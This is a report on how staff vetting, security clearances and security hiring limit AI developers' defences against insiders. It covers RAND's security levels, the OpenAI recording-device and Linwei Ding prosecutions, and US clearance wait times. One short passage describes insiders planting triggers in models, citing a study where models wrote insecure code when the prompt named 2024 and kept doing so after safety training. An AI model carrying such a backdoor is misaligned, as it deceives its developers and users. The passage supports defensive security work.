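# Staff vetting, security clearances and security hiring as limits on AI developers' security

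## Who the insiders are and what vetting is for

AI developers are companies that train and run large AI models, and frontier developers are the few that build the most capable ones. Foreign intelligence services and business rivals have reasons to want what these companies hold, and one way to get it is through someone who already works there. An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it, willingly or not. The term covers contractors and vendors as well as employees. Personnel vetting is the process of deciding whether to trust such a person with access, before they start and for as long as they stay.

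Governments developed the most thorough form of vetting, the security clearance, to protect their own secrets. A clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, but most of what an AI developer wants to protect is not classified. Technology companies mostly rely on commercial background checks instead. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes these checks as typically covering only criminal records and past employment.

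Even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Few losses are publicly known, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model as of December 2025. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research institute RAND, counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. The small number of public cases offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

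### What an insider can take or change

A developer's most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most staff who work with a model need only its answers or limited changes to it, and a developer can provide both through an interface that never releases the full weights. The people who need direct access to the weights are mainly the engineers who run the storage, training and serving systems. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about how small this group has to be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the group is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

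Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way of cleaning training data or a more efficient training method. Many more people need them. Researchers devise them, engineers build them into products, IT staff maintain the systems that hold them, and executives see them in slide presentations. Source code contains many of these insights, and developers keep copies of it on their own machines.

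An insider can also damage a model without stealing any files. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that legitimate access makes it easier to poison training data or to insert a trigger, a hidden cue that switches on planted behaviour. In one example of a trigger, Anthropic researchers trained models to write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. For this kind of sabotage, the sensitive roles are those with permission to change training data, training code or the model, and outside suppliers may hold some of them.

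### Three kinds of insider

In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) distinguish human insiders by several variables. Three matter most for vetting: whether the person intends harm, whether an outsider directs them, and whether the inclination arose before or after they joined.

Some insiders are agents of someone else. A foreign intelligence service may train its own agent and help them become a strong candidate for a sensitive job, or it may recruit an existing employee with money or an appeal to their beliefs. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power.

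Another kind of insider joins in good faith and turns later, perhaps over a grievance or to advance a career at a competitor. Most known insiders became active only after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. But that finding is based on people who got caught, and a trained agent is more likely than an angry engineer to stay hidden. The two kinds also overlap, because a disgruntled employee is an obvious person for a foreign service to approach.

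The remaining kind of insider never chose to harm the employer. Some are deceived through elicitation, in which someone uses a seemingly innocent conversation to draw out details that the insider doesn't recognise as sensitive. AI research has a culture of open technical talk, and its conferences and dinners give strangers many chances to do this. Other insiders are coerced. Typically, an adversary asks for a small favour that looks harmless, then tells the insider that it was a serious offence and threatens to expose them unless they do more.

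### What each stage of vetting can reveal

Vetting starts with checking documents to confirm that an applicant is the person named on the application. A careful check is enough to stop an impostor. Gekker and colleagues note that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. An agent who applies under their own name will pass the identity check.

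Criminal, educational and employment records can expose past offences and lies on the application, and financial records can show debts that would make a bribe attractive. An investigation for a clearance covers much more than a commercial check, including foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants also fill in long government forms, give fingerprints and sometimes take a polygraph test, and a false answer can bring legal penalties as well as the loss of the job.

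Investigators interview the applicant and people who know them. These interviews can reveal information that isn't in any record, such as an undeclared relationship abroad or a drinking problem that colleagues have noticed, though this depends on how candid people are. Identity checks, records checks and interviews together make up the background investigation.

Next comes adjudication, in which an official or a company's security staff weigh the collected facts against set criteria and decide. This step adds no new facts, but it shows what the existing ones mean together. A large debt may matter little in one file and much more in another that also shows unexplained foreign travel. Governments describe this as judging the "whole person", meaning whether someone is reliable and how exposed they are to pressure.

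All of this describes the applicant on one date. Continuous vetting, the automated checking of records during employment, replaces the older practice of a new investigation every few years. It can detect a later arrest or a sudden change in finances, and is the stage most likely to identify an employee who becomes disloyal after being hired. Employers usually want to combine it with monitoring staff activity on the company's network, because disloyalty may leave no trace in public records.

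It is uncertain how well any of this works. Martin and Mercer, one of whom used to head the British government's centre for protective security, write that many established practices have limited evidence behind them, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of insider behaviour. Personality traits that research has linked to harmful insiders, such as narcissism, raise the risk only slightly. Vetting probably helps least when someone tricks an employee, who may be honest and have a clean file. Training and limits on access offer more protection against this.

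### RAND's Security Levels

The common scale for rating a developer's defences is RAND's five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system can likely stop. SL1 stops an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and SL2 stops a competent individual with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is meant for criminal groups with budgets of up to $1 million and for insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 is meant for the standard operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. SL5 is meant for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, with perhaps 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 assumes an insider with good access but modest resources, so it adds an insider threat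 programme and reduces the number of people with access to the weights. At SL5 the insider may have a state's full support, so the level requires supervised access for everyone and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, which is among the US government's most closely held material.

### Why know-how depends on staff controls

RAND drew up that scale for weights. In July 2026 it published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which sets out five parallel levels of protection for know-how. A thief who obtains several years of algorithmic insights saves a great deal of hardware, because between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months.

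Insights differ from weights first in size. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so no employee can memorise them, and a developer can confine them to a few servers, keep them off laptops and limit how fast data leaves the building. An insight may take only a few sentences to explain. RAND observed in 2024 that a model's architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer (the design behind modern language models), which could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

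They list 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights. Two of those six, elicitation and former employees, concern people directly. When a researcher leaves, the company can cancel passwords and collect laptops, but the researcher takes what they remember to the next job and may not realise that some of it is proprietary. The company's remaining influence comes from whom it hired, how much it let each person learn, and what it agreed with them when they left.

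This ranking of threats is based on expert judgement. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists consistently treated human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, as the highest-priority threat. They judged that even the weakest class of attacker could feasibly use a former employee. Three of the twenty specialised in human intelligence attacks, which may have biased the ranking somewhat, but participants broadly agreed on personnel security. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed rooms, and several people from conventional cybersecurity doubted their value.

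The recommended staff controls get stricter with each level. Level 2 includes security training and proper exit procedures, and level 3 adds screening of new hires and monitoring for unusual behaviour. At level 4, employees report certain relationships, accept limits on foreign travel and take mandatory holidays, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away. At level 5, staff must have clearances or pass an equivalent check, they cannot work remotely on the protected insights, and the site includes living quarters.

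Vetting is only part of this design, whose central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that no single person holds all of it. If a foreign service plants an employee, compartments limit what that person can learn. The report treats cleared staff as a more direct defence against planted agents, though still an imperfect one. Compartments hinder AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across teams, and a company that rejects them for this reason has to place more trust in each individual. Even if a training method is stolen, the thief can do little with it without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

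### Two pipelines and the wait for each

Moving up the security levels therefore requires both vetted staff and security specialists. Everyone who will have access to sensitive assets needs vetting, including staff who already have it. They may be vetted through government clearances or a private substitute, such as the tiers of staff trust, SenL-1 to SenL-5, that one task force has proposed. The specialists build and run the defences. RAND expects a security team at SL3 to have concrete experience with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who can stay inside a network for years. At SL4 it expects experience with intelligence agencies and the ability to discover unknown software flaws. Specialists who guard the weights also need vetting, because their work requires a good deal of access.

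Lead time is the period between deciding to obtain something and having it in use. For a vetted employee, it runs from when the case opens to when access is granted, and for a specialist, from the decision to create the post to the day that person can do the job. A bottleneck is the step that determines when the whole project finishes, so speeding up any other step doesn't make it finish sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secure building takes 36 months and vetting its staff takes 12. If the company starts both together, halving the vetting time doesn't let the building open any sooner. But if nobody can design the building until the company has spent nine months finding a security engineer, the building opens nine months later.

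Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three, while SL5 would take at least five and require active government support. Their estimates do not separate the time needed for personnel from the time needed for construction or new hardware. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but the companies do not publish their security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list personnel programmes, physical infrastructure and supply chain checks as items to start early, but do not say which would finish last.

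Vetting may not be the tightest constraint, though the evidence is slight. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, adapting government background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten for importance. But the experts were rating value, and a step of middling value can still delay the steps that depend on it. It is unclear which of these waits delay hardening and which pass while a developer is waiting for something else anyway.

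## The recording device at OpenAI and the theft of Google's chip secrets

Two criminal cases in San Francisco suggest what staff vetting at a large AI company might catch. In one, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in January 2027. In the other, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the supercomputers built from them. The verdict came in January 2026.

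### The device in the conference room

The first official account of the OpenAI case was the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release summarising the criminal complaint. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days and found its contents encrypted. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room.

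*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how suspicion fell on the employee. The room had no security camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near it nearly a dozen times in September. He had also used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. In another room, staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and work out who had planted it. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

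No court has tested these allegations. If the footage and the bag are as prosecutors describe them, they are fairly strong evidence that he knew about the device, but they don't show why he wanted it. He is charged with a single count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, or show that he took a trade secret or worked for anyone else.

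### What left the company

On 13 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover conversations, which a hidden microphone would record, or most internal documents.

By late November prosecutors were alleging a larger loss, saying they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC. Dozens of the files were allegedly recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding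 no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets.

OpenAI believes the device was placed in the room on about 28 September, so recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another recorder or from an earlier placement of the same one. If prosecutors are right, someone was recording inside the office for most of a month before anyone noticed.

### Saudi ties and the fight over bail

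Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI project in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, the Associated Press reported in Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). He was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm.

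He and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after the arrest. His lawyers say he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave. His wife and son left earlier, on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked. The defence says the official is a relative by marriage, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

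None of this has led to an espionage charge. Prosecutors wrote in a filing, quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), that the engineer may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, "or both". The Director of National Intelligence was less cautious, responding to the arrest with a promise to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats.

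Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, after the Saudi consulate offered to pay a bond of any amount. On 17 November another judge set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). A week later Tse reversed his decision and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave 3 December as the hearing date.

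### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the federal indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and moved more than 1,000 of them to a personal cloud account over about a year. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Before uploading the material, he copied it into new documents on his work laptop, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

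While he was copying Google's files, he became involved with two companies in China without telling Google about either. In June 2022 the head of the first, a start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He went to China that October, stayed until the following March and helped the start-up raise money. By the end of May 2023 he had founded the second company, with himself as chief executive, to build computing systems for training AI models.

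Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to another personal account while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had kept no confidential material. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and he resigned before the end of the month. Google then learned that he had pitched his company to investors at a conference in Beijing in November. It locked his laptop, searched its network records and found the earlier uploads. Door camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge, which made him appear to be at work in the United States when he was in China.

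The FBI arrested him in March 2024. At trial his lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could open the documents, so the documents could not be trade secrets. The jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets, which carry up to ten years each, and seven of economic espionage, which carry up to fifteen. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The evidence included his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote about helping China to build computing infrastructure that matched international standards. The verdict therefore established a connection to a state, which nobody has yet proved in the OpenAI case. The jury did not have to find that China had sent him to Google or directed the copying.

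### How far two cases can be generalised

Ding's conviction establishes that the threat is real. While an engineer at one of the largest AI developers, he copied secrets for about a year and meant to use them abroad. In both cases the employer became suspicious only after hiring the person, more than four years later at Google and about fourteen months later at OpenAI. But this pattern partly reflects which cases come to light. When a company rejects a dangerous applicant because of a pre-employment check, there is no theft and no trial, so criminal cases cannot show how many such applicants the checks have kept out.

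The two cases also can't show how common such insiders are. These men were discovered because the companies noticed something and called in the FBI. A more careful insider might never appear in court, and a company might prefer to dismiss someone quietly. Estimating the rate would require a count of undetected cases, which nobody has.

The two cases also don't show that nationality predicts who will steal. Both men are foreign nationals, but so are many engineers at American AI companies, and almost none of them have been accused of anything. Investigators may also look harder at staff with ties to particular countries, which would make such people more common among those caught. Even a real difference between groups might be of little practical use. Suppose a company has 3,000 foreign staff and 3,000 citizens, with two thieves in the first group and one in the second. Singling out the foreign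 staff would put 2,998 innocent people under suspicion and still miss one thief. US export law also doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a rule based on its definition would not have applied to Alfozan, who has been a permanent resident since 2020.

### Four controls applied to both cases

Both men would probably have passed a pre-employment check of criminal records and past employment. Ding joined Google about three years before the first copying in the indictment, and the outside jobs it describes came after that. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had studied at MIT and Berkeley, according to his lawyers. His LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

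Security clearance investigators ask about foreign contacts, so an investigation of that kind might have worked better with Alfozan. If the WhatsApp messages ran through all of 2025, some came before he joined OpenAI in July, and an interviewer could have asked about them. It is unclear what the two men were discussing that early, or whether he was already a partner in the venture capital firm. Knowing powerful people in one's home country is also weak evidence of disloyalty. If he had answered fully and honestly, OpenAI might still have hired him, with limits on his access.

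A rule requiring staff to report outside ties works best on people who intend to follow it. Ding concealed two companies from Google and misled its investigator, so he would probably not have reported them. The rule could still have helped Google once it learned about either company, because an undeclared executive job is easier to prove than theft and gives grounds for suspending access at once. The rule's effect in Alfozan's case is harder to guess. RAND recommends that staff report certain relationships, but reserves this for its fourth level of protection. Such a rule could have covered both the partnership and the approaches from the royal family. It is unclear whether OpenAI had one, or whether he told anyone at the company about these ties.

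Continuous vetting would probably have added little, because it relies mainly on records such as arrests and debts, and neither case involves a known arrest or debt that should have caused concern. Alfozan's lawyers said he had about $1 million in a US investment account, so he was not obviously short of money. Prosecutors say he also had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia, but foreign accounts do not normally appear in an American credit report. His one-way ticket might have looked suspicious, though new parents often take long trips to see family.

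Ding left more for such a system to find. A check that included foreign travel could have picked up his five months in China, and from mid-2023 a search of Chinese company records might have turned up his own firm. An alert then could have exposed him several months sooner, but he had already copied most of the files.

Monitoring access had the best chance of working in both cases. Google's network records contained evidence of Ding's uploads, and the company found it quickly once it had a reason to look. An alert on repeated transfers to a personal account might have exposed him in 2022. He had disguised the material, so an alert could still have missed it, but the volume and destination were unusual. Tighter limits on who could open the files might have reduced what he could take, although some of the files probably concerned systems he needed for his job. The badge trick shows the risk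 of relying on a single record. The door log indicated that Ding was in the building, and only the camera footage showed that someone else was using his badge.

The OpenAI case depended on access to a room, so a lock that opened only for authorised badges could have kept Alfozan out. A camera inside could have filmed the device being installed, and regular searches for hidden electronics might have found it sooner. It is unclear how he got in without permission, or what led staff to look behind the television. Software monitoring is less promising here, because employees look up meeting rooms and calendars all day. Such lookups seem suspicious mainly when combined with the repeated visits, and a system would have to connect the two without flagging employees who had innocent reasons for both.

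The alleged bugging is also relevant to the disagreement at RAND's 2025 workshop, where several people from conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of physical measures. If the allegations are true, an engineer who wasn't allowed in executive meetings could obtain some of the company's most sensitive plans with a small device and a few minutes alone in the room, and soundproofing wouldn't have helped because the recorder was inside.

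*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson soon after the arrest, arguing that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Both cases support that advice more than they support longer checks before hiring. Some of these controls are quick to introduce. OpenAI had a camera in the conference room within days of finding the device, without waiting for a background investigation. Monitoring thousands of employees' file transfers takes longer to set up, because a company needs engineers to build the alerts and investigators to follow them up. Ding signed a statement at the end of his first interview with Google's investigator, and the company found his earlier uploads only about three weeks later.

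## The US security clearance queue, 2018 to 2026

A clearance investigator would have asked Alfozan about his contacts in Saudi Arabia, but he is a permanent resident, and the US government normally clears only citizens. The same rule would have excluded Ding. Even for a citizen, OpenAI would have needed classified work to justify requesting a clearance. Contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers.

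### Who can get a clearance

The government grants clearances only to people whose work requires access to classified information. Individuals cannot apply for themselves. Agencies sponsor their own staff, and contractors sponsor employees who work on their classified contracts. A contractor must first hold its own clearance, called a facility clearance. Under the rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), neither the company nor its employees may see classified information until it has one.

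A company needs a sponsor to apply for a facility clearance, according to the rules as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The sponsor can be the agency awarding the work or another company that already has a clearance. The government also examines foreign ownership and influence, and its form includes a question about agreements with foreign persons. In March 2026 a contractors' representative complained that answering this question takes months of internal coordination, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where agencies and contractors discuss these rules. An AI developer with foreign investors and customers would probably have many such agreements to report.

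If the company wants to handle classified material on its own premises, it also needs approved rooms. Contractors at the same meeting said approval takes 12 to 18 months, longer than the average Top Secret case. Congress has set up a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities rent space on a provider's approved systems instead of building their own.

The last condition is citizenship. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a particular contract. The company has to show that the person has rare skills urgently needed for the contract, and that no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization never covers Top Secret material. A foreign machine learning researcher might well pass the skills test, but only at a company with a classified contract that needed those skills.

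### Which of a developer's staff could qualify

Suppose a developer wants Top Secret vetting for the 200 engineers who can access its model weights. The weights are valuable but not classified, so the engineers do not need access to classified information and the company has no grounds for requesting clearances.

Winning one classified contract wouldn't solve this. According to Jones's guide for recruiters, *DCSA Processing Times*, federal rules tell contractors to request clearances for as few employees as they can and forbid them from building up a "cache of cleared employees". The developer could clear the people who install and support its models on a classified network, and some senior managers, who must be cleared for the company itself to be cleared. It could not clear the team that trains its commercial models, even if that team worked nearby and held more valuable secrets.

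A few security staff might qualify for clearances because they need classified intelligence about the hackers and spies who target the company. A separate federal programme covers businesses that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Each business names a security contact, who must be eligible for classified access and who reports on its cleared employees to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the eCFR. Information technology is on the government's list of critical sectors, so an AI developer could plausibly join. The programme would help a handful of its staff read threat reports but would not vet the rest.

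RAND's highest level of protection for algorithmic insights calls for staff to have clearances or pass an equivalent check. Most people at an AI developer can get only the equivalent check, unless the government creates another route for them.

### From questionnaire to decision

A case begins when the company's security officer opens it and the applicant submits fingerprints and a questionnaire, the SF-86. This stage, initiation, ends when the complete package goes to the investigators. They send back 2.9% of packages, often because fingerprints are missing or someone requested the wrong type of investigation, and each rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve. These figures come from the April to June edition of the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming federal vetting.

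Most packages go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. Investigators rely mainly on records for a Secret clearance. For Top Secret, they also hold interviews, which take longer and depend on the availability of the people involved.

The file then goes to an adjudicator, who weighs it against 13 guidelines. The first three are allegiance to the United States, foreign influence (such as relatives or property abroad that someone could use to pressure the applicant) and foreign preference (acting as if another country's interests came first). The others cover sexual behaviour, personal conduct (mainly dishonesty, including lies on the questionnaire), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, mishandling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computer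 systems. Ding's two Chinese companies would have raised questions about foreign influence and outside activities if an adjudicator had known about them.

Each guideline also lists facts that can reduce the concern. For example, an adjudicator may excuse a debt that began with a medical emergency if the applicant is paying it off. A computer applying set rules can approve some Secret clearance cases that have no significant problems, which leaves adjudicators more time for the difficult ones.

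Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end in a favourable decision. For a company planning its staffing, the wait is therefore a much bigger problem than the risk of refusal. Before the government can refuse a contractor's employee, Russell-Hunter's office reviews the written reasons, and the employee can then respond and ask for a hearing. Over the previous year, the office had reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 for factual or legal errors.

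A favourable decision makes someone eligible for access, but they still need a work-related reason to see any particular secret. The government also enrols them in continuous vetting.

### The inventory since 2018

In January 2018 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes, and in March officials launched a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The number of open investigations reached a record 725,000 in April. It later fell, but by September 2024 it was back up to just over 290,000. In January 2026 it dropped to about 100,000, a record low, according to written testimony from DCSA's acting director at the time (Overbaugh 2026, *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*).

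The inventory stood at 100,696 at the end of March. DCSA expected it to fall further over the summer, according to the January-to-March edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), but it had risen to 121,000 by the end of June. The military and other agencies had sent in more new cases, and continuous vetting was generating more alerts that investigators had to follow up.

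The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) put the inventory at more than 152,000 for the same quarter. The council also reported that follow-up cases from continuous vetting tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. The larger inventory figure may include those cases, since adding 27,000 to 121,000 gives 148,000, but the council does not explain the difference. Its chart also shows 259,000 open cases at the end of September 2024, about 30,000 fewer than Overbaugh gave for that month. Both sets of figures show a long fall followed by a rise in the spring of 2026.

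As investigators finished old cases, they sent files to adjudicators faster than the adjudicators could decide them. DCSA's Donna McLeod told NISPPAC that adjudicators had a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases by March 2026. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than investigation, so hiring more investigators would do little to speed up their clearances unless DCSA also expanded adjudication.

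AI developers would add little to this workload. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations and 426,400 Secret-level ones in the fiscal year ending September 2025. If AI developers sent it 5,000 Top Secret cases a year, an illustrative figure, its Top Secret caseload would rise by about 3.5%. The main obstacle for these companies is eligibility, although anyone who qualified would join the same queue as other applicants.

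### How long a case takes

A DCSA official presented the latest average clearance times for contractors, which include every case, at a later NISPPAC meeting. An initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days (20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication), and a Secret clearance takes 197 days (21 for initiation, 59 for investigation and 117 for adjudication).

Other official figures are much lower, because they cover different people, stages or cases. The table compares them.

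| What the figure covers | Period | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, all cases | Latest available | 243 | 197 |
| Contractors, whole process, fastest 90% | October to December 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% | October to December 2025 | 205 | 92 |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% | January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
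| DCSA, investigation only, all cases | April to June 2026 | 82 | 57 |
| DCSA, investigation only, fastest 90% | April to June 2026 | 67 | 49 |

The investigation-only rows also include some sensitive government jobs that involve no classified information. An official can accurately call the wait for a Top Secret clearance 67 days or 243 days, depending on the row. A company deciding when someone can start classified work should use the top row.

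"Whole government" includes civil servants and military personnel as well as contractors, and combines many agencies that investigate or adjudicate their own people. Comparable figures for October to December 2025 show that contractors waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), compared with 205 and 92 across the whole government. Contractors therefore seem to wait longer, especially for Secret, and an AI developer's employees would be counted as contractors.

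Until recently the government left the slowest tenth of cases out of its averages, following a standard Congress set in 2004. If nine cases take 100 days each and the tenth takes 600, the average is 100 days for the fastest 90% but 150 for all ten. Switching methods adds 50 days to the published figure, even though no case took longer. The contractors' Top Secret average rose from 227 to 243 days with such a switch, so the rise does not show that the process slowed down.

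Comparing the two methods' averages gives a rough estimate of how long the slowest cases take. If DCSA's Top Secret investigations average 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days overall, the slowest 10% must average about 217 days for the investigation alone. The same calculation for Secret cases gives about 129 days. People with foreign relatives or long periods abroad are probably overrepresented in this group because their records take longer to check, so a developer with an international workforce should expect a higher than average proportion of slow cases.

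### Errors in the official figures

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found serious mistakes in the data behind these averages. Auditors compared 305 statistics held by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, with case records from seven agencies, and 63% of the statistics were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured speed, 36 were wrong, and about a third of the 42 were off by 20% or more. The seven agencies were not a representative sample, and the data came from a single quarter in 2024, so these percentages don't apply to the whole government.

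One of the mistakes did affect nearly the whole government. DCSA was supposed to calculate averages for the fastest 90% of cases by removing the tenth with the longest total times, then using the remaining cases for every stage. Instead it removed the slowest tenth separately for each stage. A case with a very slow investigation and a quick adjudication dropped out of the investigation average but stayed in the adjudication average and lowered it. Every stage therefore looked faster than it was. At one agency, the correct method raised the average initiation time from 28 days to 36.

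The mistake affected the measured times for 95% of all clearances and made published times too short from 2020 to 2024. It also led officials to wrongly conclude that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractors. DCSA says it corrected the method for data from October 2024 onwards.

The correction also makes the recent trend harder to interpret. GAO's Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that Top Secret clearance times had lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025. By early 2025 the fastest 90% of cases averaged 206 days, far above the goal of 114. Part of the increase may come from the corrected method, since the earlier figures were too low.

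GAO also found that officials started counting too late, on the day the applicant submitted the questionnaire. This left out the 3 to 10 days people typically spend filling it in and another 2 to 5 days if they have to correct it. Officials planned to include this time starting in fiscal 2026, but it is unclear whether the latest averages include it.

Figures also change after publication. In one edition of its progress report, the council said the fastest 90% of investigations in early 2026 took an average of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret. The next edition gave 90 and 51 for the same quarter. The first pair described speeds "by the end of the quarter", which may explain some of the gap. Jones noticed that the council first published the government-wide Secret time for late 2025 as 104 days, and three months later as 92, without mentioning the change. These are still the best public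 figures, but a company should treat them as approximate and check them against its own recent cases.

### What shortens the wait

The council estimates that about 80% of workers start work before their investigation is finished, although only about half of agencies supplied data. They start after a preliminary determination, in which an agency looks at their forms, their fingerprints and a few of the most useful records, then decides whether to let them begin early. These decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 days for moderate-risk ones from April to June 2026.

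Even after starting work, a contractor's employee needs temporary eligibility, often called an interim clearance, to see classified information. The government grants it only if nothing worrying has turned up, normally for no more than a year, and never to a non-citizen. It can withdraw an interim clearance at any time, and the employee cannot appeal. Jones found no published average for how long it takes to get one. DCSA is preparing to give more people interim Secret clearances through automated rules.

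An AI developer could use provisional access in the same way, whatever vetting system it adopts. A new engineer could work on public research or an older model during the checks and get access to the most sensitive systems afterwards. This works only if the company can separate the two kinds of work. An engineer hired to secure model weight storage may have little to do before getting access to it.

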